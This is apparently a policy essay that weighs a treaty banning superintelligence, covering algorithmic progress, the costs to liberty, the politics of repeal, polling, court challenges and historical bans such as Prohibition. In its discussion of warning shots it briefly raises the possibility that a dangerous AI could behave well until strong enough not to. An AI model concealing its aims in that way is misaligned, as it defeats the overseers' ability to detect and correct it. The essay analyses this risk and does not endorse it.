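*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of running a finished model falls by about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. These estimates are a poor guide to how soon someone could train a banned system at home, because they don't cover the cost of training, but they matter more once such a system exists.

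### How far a ban would slow research

All these rates describe an industry that is spending huge sums to improve. The dispute is about what the rates would be under a ban.

Matthew Barnett expects small experiments to keep improving methods even under a ban. Those who drafted the treaty partly agree, so they want to restrict research as well as training. They also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another discovery like that could give inspectors very little warning.

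There is good evidence on the other side. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changing one part at a time. The changes they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain at that scale, and they estimated from other research that the remaining changes explained less than another 10-fold.

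Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. The transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, was about 6-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26-fold in runs 30 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction attributed 88% of the full gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These methods changed only occasionally, but companies kept getting more out of them by building larger models.

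If that is right, a limit on the size of training runs would also slow the measured progress in methods. A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold fall would take more than 16 years. The result should be treated with some caution, however, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large.

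A ban would also make new ideas harder to test. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and found that many improvements that looked good on small models did not work on large ones. Some methods are useful only at a large scale. For example, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time in 2019, when the best models were much weaker. Researchers limited to small clusters might therefore miss important discoveries or fail to recognise them. Yudkowsky and Soares add on the website If Anyone Builds It that illegal research would get far less funding than academic research does today.

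But a great deal of recent progress has come from better training data, which people can improve without a large cluster. In the sceptical essay's own example, training a model as good as GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small public project called nanochat matched it on one set of tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. By the essay's rough estimate, cheaper hardware accounted for 6-fold of the drop, learning methods for 5-fold, fitting the software to the machines for 2.5-fold and data for 8-fold. Even without the cheaper hardware, the cost nearly halved every year, so the 1.3-fold figure is probably too low for a ban that restricted only learning methods.

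The 60-fold figure is probably too high for a ban on superintelligence. It measures how fast developers catch up with existing models, which they can do by training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of the computation. The first superintelligence could not be built this way because there would be no existing one to copy. The faster figures apply better to a ban on "precursor" systems, many of which companies already sell.

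Nobody has measured how fast AI research progresses under an enforced ban. A rate between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year seems a reasonable guess. At that rate, a 1,000-fold fall in the computing power needed to train advanced AI would take 10 to 26 years. That is long enough for a temporary ban to work without monitoring home computers, but much too short for a permanent one.

### Research by AI, and models that anyone can copy

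These estimates mostly describe research by people. An AI that did the research would not attend conferences or answer an inspector's questions, and it might run in a data centre that complied with the limits on training. The drafters therefore want to stop development before AI can automate AI research. In August 2025 they did not think existing models could obviously speed up such work by much. That judgement looks out of date now that METR attributes most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research and development. A ban that began today might require monitoring some uses of AI from the start, and the drafters say such controls would be more invasive.

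A shortage of chips would still hold automated researchers back. Economists often use a single number, the return to research, to describe whether progress would speed up or slow down. If doubling all the research ever done more than doubles the efficiency of AI, each generation of AI researchers can build the next one faster. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress tends to slow down. Published estimates fall on both sides of this line. The Epoch AI essay offers the personal view that the need for ever larger training runs makes runaway acceleration less likely, but not impossible. The 16-chip limit would also help, because anyone working in secret could run only as many AI researchers as those chips could support.

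Publicly released models would be harder to deal with. In 2025, the best downloadable models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If a company released a dangerous model and this pattern continued, millions of home computers might be able to run, though not necessarily train, something similar a year later. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring private machines, which could begin to resemble Bostrom's surveillance scenario, and admitting they could not stop people from using the model. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be wrong in any case.

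Preventing one such release would therefore protect privacy more than catching a hundred small illegal experiments. It would also mean forbidding companies to publish some models that no one had yet proved dangerous.

### The cost to liberty

The draft would do the most harm to free expression. Each country would have to stop people from publishing, teaching, supervising or funding prohibited research. The drafters cite American nuclear law as a precedent. Since 1946, most information about making atomic weapons has been secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. It is still unclear whether the US Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

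Nuclear weapons are also a much narrower subject than AI, whose methods overlap with ordinary statistics and computer science. The treaty's technical agency could redraw the boundary of forbidden research as the field changed. A cautious student might avoid even legal work, especially since the drafters suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Cryptography may be a closer precedent. Until 1996, American export law treated encryption methods as military goods, and similar methods now protect online payments. If the agency banned too much research, the public might never find out which useful inventions it had lost.

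The draft does not forbid researchers to emigrate. But Peter Barnett warns that tracking them would be less effective if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate, so governments would be tempted to withhold passports from people who had committed no crime. Paying researchers to do other work would be much better. In 1994 several governments set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs, but those scientists had lost much of their funding when the Soviet Union collapsed. Well-paid AI researchers might be harder to satisfy. The treaty would extend freedom of movement in one respect by requiring members to offer asylum to people who reported violations and to their families.

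The loss of privacy would be small as long as officials only had to supervise training. Few organisations would attempt training runs that needed approval. Inspectors could read all the data for those runs, which might include medical records, but they could not take it away, and the operator would log their access. Monitoring the use of finished models would be far more intrusive, because people ask AI about their illnesses, marriages and politics. The monitoring software could be limited to detecting forbidden research, much as AI companies already look for attempts to make biological weapons. But once a government had a system that read everyone's questions, it could start looking for other things without users noticing.

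In an emergency, the agency's director-general could act alone to tighten the limits on training, chips and research for up to thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. The council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other members. A researcher in Brazil could therefore lose the right to publish because of a decision by two foreign governments, neither of which she could vote out. Brazil could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

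The drafters admit that a central registry of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present race is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a fair reason to prefer their treaty to a race, but it doesn't justify accepting the treaty without better safeguards. The drafters suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control. An independent court would also help, because only governments can use the draft's procedure for settling disputes, and a researcher who thought a rule was wrong could do little more than ask the agency to change it.

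Under shared control, the United States and China could each veto a permanent change to the limits, which would protect the public from an agency that kept asking for more power. But if methods improved and one government refused to lower the limits, the ban would weaken every year without anyone voting to relax it. The other government would then have to accept the growing risk, leave the treaty, or watch its own citizens more closely without knowing whether its rival was doing the same.

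## Whether voters, companies and courts would keep a ban in force

Domestic politics could end a ban even if two governments kept every promise they made to each other. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), think a halt might have to last through decades of research before anyone could safely resume work. In twenty years, Americans would elect ten new Houses of Representatives, possibly including members who were children when the ban passed, and any of those Houses could help to repeal it.

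### A disaster that nobody sees

A successful ban is hard to campaign on because voters can't see the catastrophe it prevented. Suppose that without a ban AI development would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that the ban removes it. After twenty years without a catastrophe, supporters will say the ban worked and opponents will say there was never any danger. Opponents can add that, even on the supporters' figures, there was an 82% chance of getting through those years safely without a ban. The absence of a catastrophe can't settle the argument because both sides expected it under a ban. A voter who started out thinking there was a 50% chance the danger was real has no reason to change her mind, but by then she has seen twenty years of the ban's drawbacks.

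Those costs fall heavily on a few companies, which gives them a strong reason to organise. A company that expected to gain $10 billion from repeal could sensibly spend up to $1 billion on a campaign that raised the chance of repeal by ten percentage points. Voters get the same protection from the ban whether or not they campaign to defend it, so most will not campaign.

Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents*, a philosophy paper about how to win and keep a ban, says that enforcing one requires either lasting political urgency or a moral consensus that advanced AI is deeply dangerous. It starts from an argument by Herman Cappelen, John Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein (who also co-wrote *Liberalism Forever*) that preventing small AI accidents may make extinction more likely, because people who see no harm become complacent and will not support a ban. A ban could lose support in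 the same way, by preventing the accidents that would remind people why they wanted it.

Cappelen and his colleagues suggest letting accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is right to let people get hurt for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies would describe a small accident as a fault they could fix, and a very large one might come too late. There might also be no warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was strong enough not to.

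### A ban that outlives its reasons

A ban could also last too long. Even if researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely, the ban might stay in force because too many people had come to depend on it. The company selling the best model the ban allowed would be protected from better products, so it might defend a rule it had once opposed. The officials who enforced the ban would also have a reason to keep it, since their jobs would depend on it.

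Workers who feared for their jobs might be the largest group of voters. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that if organised labour kept a ban in place for decades, it might stigmatise or forbid alignment research, which tries to get AI to do what people want, for fear that it would lead to systems that replace workers. The ban would then block the research needed to meet the condition for lifting it. They hope unions could tell safety research from work on more capable systems. That may be difficult, because a method that makes AI more reliable usually also makes it more useful to an employer.

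Pressure to repeal the ban would probably be greatest in the first few years, while AI companies still had investors, staff and plans for the next model. Twenty years later, many of those investors and employees would have moved on, and the remaining businesses would have adapted to the ban.

### What voters say they want

American support for a ban ranges from about a fifth to four fifths, depending on which alternatives pollsters offer. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, described "superhuman AI" to respondents and told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. It found that 64% wanted such AI never developed, or developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 30% said never, so the 64% that Roussel and colleagues cite as a sign of broad support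 for a moratorium fits the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement much better than a permanent one.

Three polls from 2026 asked about more specific choices. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June. Data for Progress, a polling firm, polled just over 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders–Casar proposal in September, and 68% supported it, as did 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, gave adults four options for the pace of AI development.

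| Position | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it (agree or disagree) | AI Policy Institute | 82% |
| Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | 68% |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, rather than have no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% |
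| Never develop superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette | 30% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety (one of four options) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, rather than have mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% |

Agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The 82% is good evidence that few voters want companies to build something they can't control, but we can learn little from it about what those voters would give up to prevent it. When the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory standards as an alternative, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. The institute concludes that people who chose a ban over no regulation were mostly rejecting the lack of rules.

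That conclusion is reasonable, but the 21% probably understates support for banning superintelligence alone. The ban in that question would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, and the standards already included safeguards against AI escaping human control. Someone could easily want standards for ordinary AI and a ban on superintelligence. The Data for Progress result is hard to interpret because it combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so it doesn't show which of the two people supported.

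Other polls also show that Americans want caution more than a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% chose slowing down, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed AI. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Fox News, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. These questions do mention a drawback, but slower AI is a mild one. The answers don't show whether people would accept a later cancer treatment, or a smaller pension if shares fell.

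Public concern is also less intense than the headlines suggest. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but only 38% were "very" concerned, while 35% were "somewhat" concerned. The very concerned are still numerous enough to matter in an election if AI decides how they vote. Opinion has also held fairly steady. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the share of adults with that view at 63% in February 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that another pollster found 64% in October.

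### Money and the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors try to influence elections mainly through super PACs, American political funds that may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

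Neither network proposes a ban. If a ban looked likely to pass, Anthropic would have as much to lose as OpenAI, so money that now supports regulation might well be spent on opposing the ban. Supporters of a ban would have to rely on volunteers, non-profits and perhaps unions.

The largest contest was a June primary for a Democratic seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. He told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In November, funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her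 "Data Center Darline", won. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night.

These results show that money could not make AI companies popular, but they are weaker evidence that voters will defend a ban. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win Congress. However, most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, so a general swing against the party probably explains much of the result. People also dislike data centres for local reasons. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,397 adults polled in March opposed having one in their community, mostly because of electricity costs and water use. A company could answer those complaints by building its own power plant. A ban that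 ended the construction boom would also remove the complaints, and so lose some of its support.

Win rates are a poor guide to how much influence the money bought. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the main cryptocurrency political fund won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She thinks much of the influence of such funds comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, the November defeats made it somewhat safer for them to vote against the AI industry too.

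The companies could spend far more against a ban than they did in the 2026 fights over regulation, since a ban would threaten their main business. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public, which is about 19,000 times what all the AI super PACs spent. The companies also have a tool that other lobbies lacked, their own AI. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett warns that they might use it to persuade the public, and mentions a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

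### Job losses as a source of support

Sterri and Skjelbred think fear of unemployment could sustain a ban for longer than fear of extinction could. Companies would find mass job losses harder to explain away than an accident. Unions already have members and money, and could press for a ban in many countries at once. Small businesses and employers' organisations might join them if AI threatened their finances.

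This would work only if the job losses came quickly. If AI replaced workers gradually, some would find new jobs, governments would make small concessions, and many of the rest would blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as a basic income. They admit that this is "ethically dubious", and that sudden unemployment could lead to an authoritarian government or give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI. It would also require some campaigners to speed up automation while others organised its victims, which would discredit the campaign if the public found out.

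They reject a ban on using AI before workers feel the threat, saying it would have weak public support and be a temporary victory at best. Investors could keep funding research while working to overturn the ban. When it ended, companies would release much stronger systems all at once, which would eliminate more jobs and be more dangerous than a gradual release.

The polls make their timetable look too pessimistic. According to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. People can evidently worry about losing work before mass unemployment arrives, so campaigners may not need to make anything worse. A bigger problem is that a ban on superintelligence would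 not protect most of these workers. An accountant could lose her job to an existing model that the ban would leave legal. Once she noticed this, she might stop supporting a narrow ban or ask for a much broader one.

### What people would lose

Voters who depend on AI could turn against a ban even if they still feared AI. Peter Barnett expects the drawbacks of restricting AI to become more obvious as businesses, armies and people in their private lives come to rely on it. Some people will have AI companions, some will be receiving medical treatments that came from AI discoveries, and many will have savings in companies that counted on further progress. Firms can also promise future cures that they say a ban would prevent, and nobody can check the promise while the ban is in force.

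Some evidence links using AI with supporting it. Bryson Gillette found that 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, among the highest shares of any group. But enthusiasts are more likely to use AI, so the poll does not show that using it changed anyone's mind. Gallup (2026), however, reports that Generation Z has become more negative about AI despite adopting it. People can rely on a product and resent it, as many do with social media, although they may still object if a government tries to take it away.

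Peter Barnett wants a ban to let people keep existing models because this would reduce political opposition. A nurse who uses AI to write her notes, for example, could keep her software and would miss only future improvements. A ban on every system with a "precursor" trait would lose this advantage, because she might have to stop using her software the week the law took effect.

Keeping the models has political drawbacks too. AI companies would keep earning money they could spend on repeal. Employers would keep finding new uses for the models, which would eliminate more jobs and also show people what a better model might do. The exemption would reassure the nurse but disappoint the accountant, and a lasting majority might need both.

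### Ways to bind later governments

Supporters could try to protect a ban from changes in public opinion. American law offers several ways to do this, and the ones that are harder to undo generally leave voters with less control.

| Device | How a later government could undo it | Cost in democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes a new law, or the president declines to enforce the old one | Small, because ordinary elections can change it |
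| Independent agency | The president replaces its leaders, or Congress cuts its powers or budget | Moderate, because unelected officials set the limits |
| Treaty | The president withdraws, or Congress passes a conflicting law | Larger, because foreign governments share control of the rules |
| Constitutional amendment | Two thirds of both chambers and 38 of the 50 states approve another amendment | Largest, because a small minority can block repeal |

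Once Congress passed a ban, it could remain law for years after most voters had turned against it. While the Senate keeps its rule that most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, 41 senators could prevent repeal, though the same rule makes a ban difficult to pass in the first place. A president who opposed the ban could still tell prosecutors to drop their cases without going through Congress.

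An independent agency used to offer some protection against this. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has now let presidents fire the heads of most such agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. A company could therefore ask a judge to decide afresh what counts as superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a cabinet department, whose head the president could have fired even before the Court's change.

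Kornbluh would rather put specific duties and deadlines in the law. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. The agency would have its own source of funding, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules. For a ban, the law could set a low compute threshold that applied until officials replaced it, so a president could not weaken the ban by leaving posts empty. Citizens' suits might be less useful for a ban, since federal courts usually require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and a slightly higher risk of extinction may not count as one.

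Treaties are less permanent than they look. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A treaty mainly discourages a country from leaving because other countries may retaliate or resume the banned work themselves.

A constitutional amendment would be by far the hardest form of ban to undo, although the United States repealed Prohibition. Thirteen states can block any amendment, including a repeal, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. The amendment would have to define what it banned. Congress could not lower a computation limit written into the amendment as better methods reduced the computation needed, but if the amendment left the definition to Congress, a later majority could narrow it until the ban covered nothing.

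A statute with strong default rules and a guaranteed vote on renewal every few years seems the best of these choices. It would keep a president from quietly abandoning the ban, and it would make the ban's defenders explain before each vote why the country still needed it. Other governments would have to accept the risk that a vote would end the ban.

### Speech and property in the courts

Companies that failed to stop a ban in Congress could challenge it in court. Their best argument would probably be that it violates the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But courts also let governments regulate what code makes machines do. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

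A limit on the size of training runs would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. The government could argue that it was regulating what people did with large computers, regardless of their ideas. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1968, in a case about burning draft cards, such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than necessary.

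A ban on publishing algorithms would be much more vulnerable in court, because officials would have to read a paper to know whether it was illegal. Courts usually uphold such a law only if the government has a compelling reason and the law is very precise, and they are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. One precedent that would help the government is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to give training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful methods. But the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on any subject, whereas this ban would stop researchers from publishing algorithms even when they worked independently.

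Courts might therefore keep the limits on hardware and strike down some of the limits on research. The cost of training would then fall faster, and officials would have to lower the thresholds sooner. Judges could also strike down criminal penalties too vague for people to know what was illegal. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would invite that challenge.

Companies could also ask for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but the Supreme Court has long allowed governments to make a business worthless without paying if the purpose is to prevent harm. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation after the state banned alcohol, although his buildings lost most of their value. A chip owner would have an even weaker case if she could still use her chips for weather forecasts or existing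 models.

Her claim would be stronger if officials seized the chips. A company might also have a claim if inspectors passed its methods to a foreign government, because the Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. Such claims would make a ban more expensive but would not usually stop it. Congress could choose to pay more than the Constitution requires. Companies would then have less reason to campaign for repeal, though taxpayers might object to the added cost.

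## How long earlier bans on technologies lasted, and what they did to government

The United States banned alcohol nationwide by constitutional amendment, and the ban lasted just under fourteen years before it was repealed. Other bans and halts have lasted from a few months to more than sixty years, and most had very little effect on ordinary people's liberty. These eight cases come up often in arguments about AI.

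| Case | Who forbade what | Enforcement | Breach or end | Effect on liberty and state power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol Prohibition, 1920–1933 | The US Constitution: making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks | Federal agents, state police and courts | Mass evasion, then repeal by amendment | Large: fuller prisons, weaker privacy, lasting federal policing |
| Recombinant DNA halt, 1974–1975 | Leading biologists: some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | Voluntary | No known breach; safety rules replaced it | Small: committees review some research |
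| Partial Test Ban Treaty, since 1963 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and later over 100 others: nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Countries monitor one another from a distance | Members moved tests underground; France and China stayed out | Almost none |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Most of the world's countries: biological weapons | No inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for about 17 years | Small for most citizens |
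| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 | Nearly all countries: nuclear weapons, except for five powers | International inspectors, export controls, sanctions | Three countries never joined and one left | Small for most citizens, but governments have used force over suspected weapons |
| American nuclear power, about 1978–2023 | No national ban, but strict federal rules and some state bans | Licences and inspections | New plants became too expensive; one finally opened in 2023 | Small: a powerful regulator for one industry |
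| German nuclear power, since 2011 | Parliament: all nuclear power stations, in stages | Legal closing dates | Companies obeyed; the last reactors closed in 2023 | Small: courts made the state compensate owners |
| Human cloning and inherited gene editing, since the 1990s | Many governments: creating cloned or gene-edited babies | Licences, research funding, criminal law | One scientist produced edited babies; no confirmed clone | Small: controls on clinics and laboratories |

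### The Prohibition years

The Eighteenth Amendment outlawed "intoxicating liquors" without defining "intoxicating." Congress later set the limit at 0.5% alcohol in the Volstead Act. The historian Jack Blocker explains in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* that this stunned brewers, who had expected moderate-strength beer to stay legal. It also shocked voters who had wanted to control other people's drinking but not their own. A ban on superintelligence could surprise people in the same way if officials defined the word after the ban passed, or if a clause about "precursors" covered software they used at work.

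Prohibition reduced drinking more than people commonly think. The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. VoxEU's *Legalise it* reports that people drank 63% less alcohol in 1934 than in 1910, though mass poverty may also have reduced drinking in 1934, and the figure may omit some illegal alcohol. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* reports a smaller effect, saying that consumption soon returned to about two thirds of its old level after 1921. Even the Cato Institute, which calls Prohibition a failure, accepts that restricting a product's supply raises its price and reduces consumption. Cutting drinking by a third is a real gain for public health, but a ban on superintelligence would be nearly worthless if it stopped only a third of the attempts to build it.

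Many people got around the Volstead Act through its exemptions for medical, religious and industrial alcohol. George Remus, a lawyer turned bootlegger, set up a drug company and bought distilleries so that he could legally hold whiskey, then arranged for his own shipments to be hijacked. Others tried to remove the poisons from industrial alcohol, and sometimes failed. A ban on AI would leave far more legal uses for chips than the Act left for whiskey, so inspectors should expect similar tricks, such as data centre operators falsely claiming to run permitted models.

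The campaigners who had won Prohibition expected the states to do most of the policing, and they kept the federal force small. They exempted its agents from civil service rules because they wanted to hire committed teetotallers, but they mostly got political appointees. When agents later had to take the civil service tests, 60% failed, according to the historian Richard Hamm's *Enforcing Prohibition with a massive new federal force of poorly trained agents*. In six years 752 officials lost their jobs for misconduct, mainly drunkenness and bribery. Agents killed 89 people by their own count, while a group campaigning for repeal put the deaths from enforcement at about 1,000. In 1930 front-line Prohibition agents outnumbered the FBI's field agents by about four to one.

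During Prohibition, federal courts took on work that local police courts used to do. The Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts* counts an average of 75,400 new criminal cases a year from 1921 to 1933, compared with 17,269 from 1904 to 1917. Judges coped largely by accepting guilty pleas, which accounted for more than 88 percent of liquor convictions in 1930. Federal prisons held 3,720 people on an average day in 1920 and 13,352 in 1933.

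The Supreme Court also gave the police more power. In 1925 it let officers search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe it contained alcohol. In 1928 it let them tap telephones without a warrant, because they had not entered the suspect's property. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, but the Court did not overturn its 1928 ruling until 1967. The police still use the 1925 exception for cars.

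Prohibition agents tended to go after people who were easy to catch. According to S-USIH's *Review of The War on Alcohol*, the historian Lisa McGirr found that they systematically targeted small dealers, who were often poor immigrants or members of other minorities, while richer people could pay bribes. The Nation's *America's Long Hangover* describes one of her cases, a raid near Richmond, Virginia, in which police killed a black man and his wife over a quart of whiskey. Under a ban on possessing certain AI models, students and small businesses would be the easy targets, because large companies can defend themselves.

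### Whether repeal was a failure or a correction

Prohibition was written into the Constitution, but it ended less than ten months after Congress approved an amendment to repeal it. Around 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had helped write the Eighteenth Amendment, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Time's *Humming Bird to Mars* repeated the remark three years later, when Texas voted for repeal. Congress had approved the repeal amendment in February 1933, and the last state needed ratified it on 5 December. According to the National Constitution Center, this is the only amendment that the states have ratified through specially elected conventions.

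Blocker thinks the Great Depression was the main reason for the repeal of Prohibition. In 1928, after eight years of bootlegging and gang violence, voters still chose Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, over an opponent who wanted to end it. Four years later, voters were desperate for jobs and the government badly needed money. Federal revenue from taxes on spirits had fallen from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. The Federal Judicial Center gives more weight to a presidential commission that documented the failures of enforcement in 1931 and convinced many people that nobody could fix them. The two explanations are compatible, but the 1928 election suggests that bad enforcement alone would not have ended the ban so soon.

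The country's institutions stayed stable even though Prohibition itself was unstable. Elections and courts kept working, and the public ended the ban by the proper constitutional procedure. It seems fair to call this error correction, although it was slow and incomplete. New federal criminal cases fell from 82,675 to 34,152 in a single year, but the rate of imprisonment kept rising until about 1940. The agencies and police habits that had grown up around the ban were much harder for voters to get rid of than the ban itself. Harry Anslinger, who had started at the Prohibition Bureau, took over the new Bureau of Narcotics in 1930 and used many of the same methods against other drugs. McGirr argues that Prohibition gave the federal government a lasting role in fighting crime.

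The repeal of Prohibition may also have done more harm than good. David Jacks and his co-authors found that homicide rates fell by 14.7% in cities that allowed alcohol again. But earlier research had found large increases in infant deaths, and they conclude that repeal most likely made public health worse overall. Democracies can correct policies that voters dislike, which are not always the policies that do the most damage. A deep recession could persuade voters to lift a ban on superintelligence even if the danger had not changed, and they might not get another vote if they regretted building it. Americans who regretted repeal could campaign to bring back Prohibition, which two fifths of Americans still supported in the late 1930s.

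### Bans on weapons

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has probably lasted because it required so little of its members. Countries could keep testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing. Governments could also detect banned explosions by their fallout or by satellite, so they did not need inspectors.

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed, although Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* treats the treaty as the moratorium's permanent form. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 with a series of tests that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The treaty came two years later, after the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war over Cuba, and it was narrower because it allowed underground tests. Countries used those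 tests to keep improving their bombs. A similar exception would ruin a ban on superintelligence, because development could continue.

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids a class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

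*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, concludes that the lack of formal verification allowed such violations. Secrecy also depended on the state's power to silence doctors and stop scientists from leaving. Dictatorships may be better than democracies at enforcing a ban at home, but they are probably also better at cheating on one. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from its years of cheating, but a country that worked secretly on superintelligence for as long might well gain one.

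*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI because the treaty sets out what countries promise and a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, sends inspectors to check whether they keep those promises. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

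The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because some of these governments relied on American promises to defend them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also let five powers keep their weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a much stronger plan that governments considered in the 1940s, which would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. That plan failed, and the strongest countries later succeeded in imposing a ban mainly on everybody else. A superintelligence ban would have to bind the United States and China themselves. The closest precedents are the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but most generals valued those weapons less than nuclear ones.

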